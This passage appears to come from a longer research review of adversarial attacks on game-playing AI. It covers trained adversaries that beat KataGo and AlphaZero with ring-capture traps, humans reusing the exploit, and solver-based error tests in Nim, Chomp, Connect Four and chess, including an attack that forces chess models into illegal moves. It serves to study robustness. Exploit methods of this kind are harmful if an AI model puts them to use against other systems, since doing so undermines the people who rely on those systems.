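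To test KataGo's judgement more directly, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo, playing with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more visits to find a winning move. They did the same for six positions in which the ring was captured only three moves after the decisive mistake.

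| Visits | Ten decisive positions: correct move | Six three-move traps: correct move |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo missed the sixth trap even at a million visits and solved it at 2.5 million.

Distance alone can't explain the errors in the second group. After KataGo's mistake, the adversary replies, KataGo moves once more, and the adversary captures the ring. With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are only 8 million sequences of three moves, so in the hardest case KataGo's search was not much more efficient than trying every sequence. The policy head may give the adversary's reply a very low probability. The search may also have to refute many defences one by one, because the value head rates each as safe until the search reaches the capture. This fits the games in which KataGo's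 estimate collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

With more training, the adversary learned to set traps that required KataGo to look further ahead. In 25 sampled wins by the earlier version, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 wins by the finished adversary against KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

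Other exploits stop working with much less search. Even when the passing adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% at 8 visits to 8% at 16. The pointless stones that Lan and colleagues added to boards already caused fewer errors at 50 visits. The ring error persists with much more search, which fits undertraining or a misgeneralised rule better than a collection of unrelated errors.

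KataGo can also fail at long tasks for another reason. Wang and colleagues built a board on which White repeatedly threatens to separate Black's groups, and Black wins by answering each threat with an obvious connecting move. Playing against itself, KataGo lost 40% of the time as Black. They suspect KataGo struggles because it must answer every threat correctly. A player who needs ten such replies and gets each one right 95% of the time will make at least one mistake in 40% of games.

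### DeepMind's attack on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind independently trained an adversary to play Go against a fixed copy of DeepMind's own AlphaZero, which used 800 visits per move (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022). Like the attack on KataGo, theirs used the victim's own policy head to predict its replies.

When the adversary trained against AlphaZero at the full 800 visits from the start, it won about 20% of its games. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% when it started against AlphaZero at one visit and moved up through 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Wang and colleagues read the win rate from their chart as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

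This AlphaZero was probably weaker than the KataGo that lost 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits. Because this AlphaZero had never played a person, Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through chains of matches between other programs. Their estimates ranged from about the level of the 300th-best human player to slightly better than any human.

Timbers and colleagues don't describe how their adversary won. Adam Gleave, who helped lead the attack on KataGo, thinks it used a different exploit, because an example board in an earlier version of the Timbers paper didn't look like the result of capturing a large ring. The Timbers result therefore shows that an adversary can beat a second program despite its search, but not that the second program had the same blind spot.

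They also found that the better player can be easier to exploit. A second version of AlphaZero, whose value head had learned from estimates 25 moves ahead instead of final results, won about 77% of its games against the first but lost about 40% to its adversary, twice as many as the first version did. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in a digital card game, where programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against attackers trained to beat them. The paper credits search for the advantage, but it trained only one attacker against each program.

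### Transfer to other Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the weakness to rings is peculiar to KataGo. They played their adversary, without further training, against two other programs that learned by self-play, Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits and ELF OpenGo at 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo at 128 visits, the level at which KataGo surpasses the best humans. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

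These win rates are low but surprising for a beginner-level player. Tony Wang has pointed out that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top professional would rank among the best 250 players. The adversary won by capturing rings, even though its search kept predicting that its opponents would move like KataGo.

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo both did badly with rings in Wu's hand tests, so the adversary's low win rates against them don't mean that they judge rings well. Wu thinks the win rates are low mainly because the adversary trained specifically to beat KataGo, and that differences in style may also make the rings harder to set up.

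The experienced player who suggested that the adversary had memorised its victim's habits points out that the adversary is losing during the long set-up, when many moves by the victim would ruin its plan. It could learn a careful approach that leaves any opponent few ways to escape, or a careless one that leaves many escapes but not the ones KataGo tends to choose. In this player's view, training against KataGo alone rewards the careless approach, so a different program, equally unaware of the danger, may save its ring by accident. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often gives the victim several more chances, because KataGo rarely takes them.

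Attacks on KataGo are also specialised to particular versions of the network. After Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary further against the May 2023 network, its win rate against the original network at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 56%. The passing adversary kept beating the newest network it trained on, but its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22%.

### A strategy that people can use

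People have used the ring attack against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS server. Nobody involved in the research ran the program.

Pelrine also won after giving the program handicaps of 3, 5 and 9 extra stones, placed on the board before play begins. With nine, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. In the nine-stone game, the program's stones formed a ring around his inner group from the start. He had encircled that ring by move 141, when the program could still easily have saved it. The program resigned at move 227.

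He beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits in the same way. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. The experienced player noticed that people usually close off every escape once they have a winning position. Most human players are less reliable against KataGo than the adversary is, because they have practised less against KataGo's habits, but what they learn seems to carry over better to other programs.

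The blind spot is unlikely to depend on an exact pattern of stones, because a human can also carry out the attack. Pelrine's games share only a general plan with the adversary's, not the same moves, and the programs he beat have different networks.

By contrast, nobody could work out the pixel changes in a typical adversarial image by eye, although image classifiers also make some mistakes that people can understand. But knowing how to cause an error doesn't reveal what the network is computing. A player could use the ring attack equally well whether the network was trained on too few examples or learned a faulty way to count liberties.

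### What shared failures can prove

Transfer alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because adversarial images also transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues found that they do so especially between networks that arrange their features alike. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all have convolutional networks and learned from self-play, so they may share fragile features, gaps in their training games, or a faulty rule.

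The programs misjudge the same finished rings, but the adversary's sequence of moves for creating a ring works well mainly against KataGo. People can also build new rings that program after program overrates, which should not happen if each network simply had its own scattered errors.

The weakness also appears in Ju and colleagues' network, which never played against itself, and in Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which has no convolutions. All these programs trained on games with too few rings, which suggests that undertraining is at least part of the cause.

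But a shortage of examples doesn't by itself explain why the programs err in the same direction. Wu's counting rule would explain it, and so would a tendency to treat any large group as safe. Researchers could compare these two explanations by giving several programs the same rings and checking whether their errors depend more on the number of liberties or the size of the group.

### What the cost of the attack shows

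The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, whereas an attacker with access to an image classifier's parameters can often fool it with a single gradient calculation. Several things besides rarity added to the compute the attack needed, so this difference alone doesn't show that KataGo's weakness is much rarer than an image classifier's.

KataGo's search meant that each game in the later stages of training took a lot of compute to produce. The total compute needed also depends on the win rate the attacker wants. The adversary won 65% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training, and 94% after 1,206. The last thousand GPU-days raised the win rate at 4,096 visits by less than two percentage points, though they included training against much deeper search.

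KataGo takes far less compute to beat when it plays without search or the patch against early passing. Training the passing adversary took only 20 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues also wrote a program that needs no training and plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. It won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's network, but did badly once KataGo used four or more visits.

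An attack also takes more compute when it has to reach the positions through play. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the attacks on Go programs with MADRID, a fast method that needs no training and looks for situations in which a program plays badly. Its speed can't be compared directly with the compute used by the ring attack, because finding a bad position is easier than forcing an opponent into one.

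Self-play may also make exploits hard to find. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to find the easy exploits and train the program against them, leaving mainly the difficult ones for an outside attacker. The undertraining explanation predicts this, since the remaining weaknesses should lie in positions that self-play seldom reaches. But a rare failure of a learned rule would be just as hard to find, and so would an adversarial example that an attacker could reach only through a long sequence of moves.

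Most of the effort went into finding the weakness. KataGo had been available since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness to rings before their adversary did. After Pelrine studied the adversary's games, he could beat other programs without training a new network for each one. The usual attack on image classifiers, by contrast, takes little computation per picture, but the attacker has to calculate a new change for each one.

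## Tests in games whose correct answers are known

To show that KataGo has misjudged a position, researchers rely on a deeper search, a strong human player or the way the game ended. This evidence can show that KataGo misjudges rings, because the capture eventually happens, but it can't provide an error rate, since no one can take 10,000 random middle-game positions and count how many KataGo gets wrong. In a solved game such as Connect Four, where the correct result of every position is known, researchers can measure how often a network errs on common positions, rare positions or any other class they can define.

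### The part of Go that a solver can check

Some Go endgames also have exact answers. If safe stones divide the board into small separate areas, a solver can analyse each area and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 composed endgame puzzles in which White, moving first, wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58% of the puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As they raised the visit limit towards 102,400, the success rate first rose and then fell. KataGo failed to solve one puzzle, which had only one winning move, even with a much longer search.

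KataGo also played against the solver from a set of easier positions, using 500 visits. It kept its winning position in 90.8% of these games. Some of its mistakes involved long corridors of empty points, where several moves have nearly the same value and KataGo often plays a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

These errors are much smaller than losing a ring, and they occur in puzzles that people composed to be hard. They still show that KataGo has weaknesses that were found without an adversary. But the solver works only when most of the board is settled, so it can't solve a fight over a large ring.

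### Nim and the trouble with parity

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The heap sizes, written in binary one under another, show who is winning. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making the number of ones in every column even.

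For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the number of 1s in each column is one, two, one and five. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2, or 0010.

In *Impartial Games*, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They tested whether the value head distinguished winning positions from losing ones, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

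| Heaps | Possible positions | Value head correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

In the five-heap example above, the policy head gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight counters, a losing move. The search still hadn't settled on the winning move after more than four million simulations. The percentages Zhou and Riis report imply that it had tried that move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million.

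The answer is hard to learn because it depends on parity, or whether a count is odd or even. If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd. Suppose the board has 100 places that may each hold a counter. Someone who can see only 99 of them knows nothing about who is winning. A network therefore can't start with a rough rule based on part of the board and gradually improve it, whereas in Go, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. Wrong results make parity even harder to learn, and self-play produces many of them while the program is weak, so more games of the same quality may help very little.

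Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap game. In one, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that stored a separate entry for each position. The policy table found the right move about twice as often as the policy head, although the value table did no better than the value head. In the other, they kept the networks but gave each player their own heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The policy head learned this within ten rounds of training.

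Self-play on five heaps evidently produced enough information for a table to learn from, but the network made poor use of it, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain that result. The collapse at seven heaps is harder to interpret because missing data and parity could both have contributed. If 500 rounds of training each used 100 games of the length that random play produces, the five-heap program encountered about 130 positions for every possible one, but the seven-heap program encountered only slightly more than one. The programs also used a small network that processes the heaps in order, although the order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis don't claim that no AlphaZero-style program could master the game.

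KataGo's failure looks different from that of the seven-heap Nim network, which seems to have learned no useful rule for judging positions. KataGo judges most groups very well but fails when they form a ring. The Nim result shows that a network can fail to learn a simple rule despite seeing plenty of examples, but it doesn't show that KataGo learned a faulty rule.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which plays correctly from every position. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player can win by taking both counters from the larger heap, after which every move is forced. A program that has memorised this opening move is a champion, even if it can't evaluate any other position. Self-play rewards winning, so it may stop improving programs once they can lead games into positions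 they already play well.

### Lost positions that the program goes on to win

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers in Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

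They trained one version of the program in the usual way. For another, they added a term to the loss that rewards the policy head for choosing the solver's best moves:

loss = policy loss + value loss + λ · solver loss

where λ sets the weight of the new term. The search and the value head's targets stayed as they were. The table shows how often each version chose one of the solver's best moves, both in its own games and in positions that Kong and colleagues reached with random moves.

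| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
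| Connect Four | With solver | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

On both Chomp boards, the standard program's first mistake was always its opening move. Every training game begins from that position, so rarity can't explain the error. The solver's help corrected the error, which suggests that the network could represent better play but the search had been giving it poor training targets.

A position's rarity still seems to matter. On the 10 × 11 board, the program with solver training played every full game perfectly but chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it plays worse in positions that perfect play never reaches.

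The standard program also did much better on square Chomp boards. In the sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, it found the solver's move whenever it had a winning one. Game size can't explain this, because a 10 × 10 board has about twice as many possible positions as a 9 × 10 board. But square Chomp has a simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. This rule is easy to learn, but following it leads to fewer than 100 different positions, so a program could memorise them instead. Kong and colleagues didn't report tests on random square-board positions, which could have shown whether the program had learned the rule or memorised the positions.

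They also looked for the self-confirming loop that might preserve KataGo's error about rings. In the standard program's Connect Four games, they found 814 positions where the player to move was losing according to the solver. That player won from 117 of them, or 14.4%, because the opponent missed the refutation. In standard Chomp, the share was 3% to 4%.

Wrong results at this rate wouldn't create a blind spot if they were spread evenly. If the Connect Four players lost from the other 85.6% of those positions, the average result would be 0.144 − 0.856 = −0.71, and a value head that learned this average would still predict a loss. It would confidently predict a win in some class of positions only if the missed refutations were concentrated there. Kong and colleagues don't say whether they were.

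Solver training didn't consistently reduce these wrong results either. Their share was 17.4% in Connect Four and 14.0% on the 9 × 10 Chomp board, but zero on the 10 × 11 board. Better choices by the policy head therefore don't guarantee better data for the value head.

Kong and colleagues note that they didn't compare solver training with methods such as Go-Exploit, in which Trudeau and Bowling start games from archived positions. That comparison would help show how much of the problem comes from missing positions and how much from poor targets in the positions the program reaches.

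### Chess endgames with every position checked

Chess is unsolved, but endgame tablebases list the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them in *On the Road to Perfection* to test Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

On about 1.58 million positions from the queen against rook endgame, the policy head of an early network made 141,104 mistakes, and that of a strong network made 4,011, or 0.25%. The strong network made 46 mistakes with 400 simulations per move and one with 1,600.

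Haque and colleagues grouped the positions by how many moves by either player remained before checkmate. They grouped drawn positions by the length of the longest loss that a wrong move could lead to. The policy head made errors more often in groups with fewer positions, even when checkmate was close. Haque's 2021 master's thesis, also titled *On the Road to Perfection*, reports that group size predicted these errors better than distance to checkmate did. Search removed this pattern, and the remaining mistakes were mostly in positions far from checkmate.

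This is at most indirect evidence for undertraining, because a tablebase contains each position once, however often it arises in play. A small group might contain positions that come up constantly in Leela's games. Haque leaves counting positions in the training games to future work.

Endgames with more pieces were harder. In a sample of about 830,000 positions with queen and rook against queen, the policy head made mistakes in 1.86%, and 1,600 simulations reduced this to 0.028%. Search can also make a correct decision worse. In one of the positions, the policy head chose a winning move, but the search switched to a drawing move after 37 simulations and didn't settle on a winning move again until after 80,187 simulations. The value head was wrong about many of the positions that followed. A long win didn't always lead to mistakes, since Leela chose a winning move from the start in the position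 with the longest win in that endgame, 131 moves counting both sides.

### Forcing chess models to make illegal moves

The rules of chess provide another exact test, because a move is either legal or not. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. The networks don't search, and they aren't given the board, so they have to infer where the pieces are. The best of them predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games.

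The attacker plays White and may make only legal moves. On each turn, it chooses the move that makes the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It wins if the network makes an illegal move at any point in the game. Balogh and Jelasity attacked each network from 1,000 openings taken from its training games.

The attack succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million games of random legal moves, but in only 38% to 39% of games against one trained on 16 million human games. At first sight, the network trained on human games seems to have learned the rules better.

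Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the second network was instead keeping games close to the positions it had trained on, because it had learned to predict sensible moves as well as legal ones. They repeated the attack from openings in which each player had made 30 random moves. The attack's success rate rose to 86%, and even an opponent that moved at random made the network fail in 50% of games, up from 11%. The network's apparent grasp of the rules had depended partly on familiar positions, as would be expected if it were undertrained on unusual ones.

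Training on random games covers a much wider range of positions, but it didn't produce a reliable network. Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to 10 million reduced failures against a random opponent from 95% to 67%. Against the attacker, failures fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%. Playing typical positions much better therefore gave the network almost no protection against an opponent that looked for positions it played badly.

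Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the attack finds whole regions where the network fails, not just isolated mistakes. The attack was designed for a network that always plays its most probable move, but it worked at least as well against most networks when they chose at random among their top four moves. Some networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Missing data contributed to this failure, but these networks must also have learned the rules in a way that depended on the length of the game.

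### Why finding an exploit says little about its cause

Suppose that a network misjudges 1% of rare positions. An attacker who tries 10,000 of them will find about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 errors. If the error rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

An attacker that tries 10,000 positions at random has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one error if the network's error rate is 1% or 0.1%, and a 63% chance if it is 0.01%. A real attacker has a better chance because it learns which positions to try.

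Undertraining, a misgeneralised rule and image-style fragility could all produce an error rate of 0.1%. At that rate an exploit almost certainly exists, whatever the cause, so finding one is no reason to prefer any of the three explanations. Exploits can exist at much lower error rates too. When checked against tablebases for the endgame with a king and pawn on each side, Leela made mistakes in only 52 of 4.7 million positions at 1,600 simulations, but an attacker who could reach those 52 would have several exploits to choose from.

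Testing a repair only on positions that the original network got wrong can also make the repair look better than it is. Suppose each training run produces errors on a different, random 1% of positions. An attacker collects 100 errors from one network. A second network, trained on the same data with different random starting parameters, will get about 99 of those positions right. If someone had added the 100 positions to the second network's training games, the extra data would seem to have fixed the errors, although retraining without it would have had the same effect.

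KataGo's errors on rings are more consistent, since the cyclic adversary wins nearly every new game against it and other programs misjudge the same rings. The useful comparison is between how often a network fails on new positions produced by the same method and how often it fails on other equally rare positions.

### Matching positions by rarity

Connect Four would suit such a comparison, because a solver can label every position and training runs are fairly cheap. The experiment could go as follows:

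1. Train several networks by self-play and record how often each position occurs in the training games.
2. Train an adversary against one network, then freeze it and let it play new games. Collect positions from these games at fixed points, whether or not the network misjudges them.
3. For each one, pick a random legal position that occurred about equally often in training, has the same true result and takes the solver about as long to settle.
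4. Compare the network's error rates on the two groups.
5. Train new networks with starting positions chosen so that rare and common kinds of position appear equally often, leaving out the test positions themselves. Measure both groups again, then train a new adversary with the same amount of computation.

About 2,000 positions in each group would be enough to detect a large difference in error rates. If the true rates were 1% and 3%, the expected counts would be 20 and 60 errors, a gap of more than four standard errors if the positions were independent. Positions from the same game are not independent, so the experimenters should take only one from each game.

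Go-Exploit is a starting point for the fifth step, but it doesn't equalise how often positions appear. Its archive can hold many copies of the same position, so it samples common positions more often. The experimenters would have to remove duplicates and then give extra weight to rare kinds of position. A control group of networks should train for as long on ordinary self-play, to show how much the errors change from one run to the next.

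| Main cause | Before equalising | After equalising | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | Similar error rates in both groups | Both groups improve to about the level of common positions | Finds far fewer errors |
| Misgeneralised rule | More errors in the adversary's group, mostly sharing one visible property | The random group improves first; the adversary's group improves late, and all at once | Keeps using the same property until the network learns a better rule |
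| Adversarial examples | More errors in the adversary's group, with no shared property | Both groups may improve, but the gap remains | Easily finds new errors, including some close to common positions |

The result would depend on what the experimenters count as equally rare. Nearly every individual middle-game position is rare, so they would also need to match broader features, such as the numbers of discs and immediate threats. But they shouldn't match the property they suspect of causing the errors. For example, if both groups contained equal numbers of Go positions with closed rings, a faulty rule about rings would affect both equally and the comparison would not reveal it.

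Equalising frequency could also fail for a reason that none of the three explanations covers. If neither side can refute a bad position, extra self-play games from it will add more wrong results to the network's training data. The experimenters could train half of the new networks on the solver's results instead of self-play results. If only those networks improved, the main problem would be wrong results rather than too few positions.

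Connect Four has no obvious equivalent of a ring, so the experiment would show how self-play networks can fail but would not settle why KataGo fails. The held-out test on families of rings would examine KataGo's weakness more directly.
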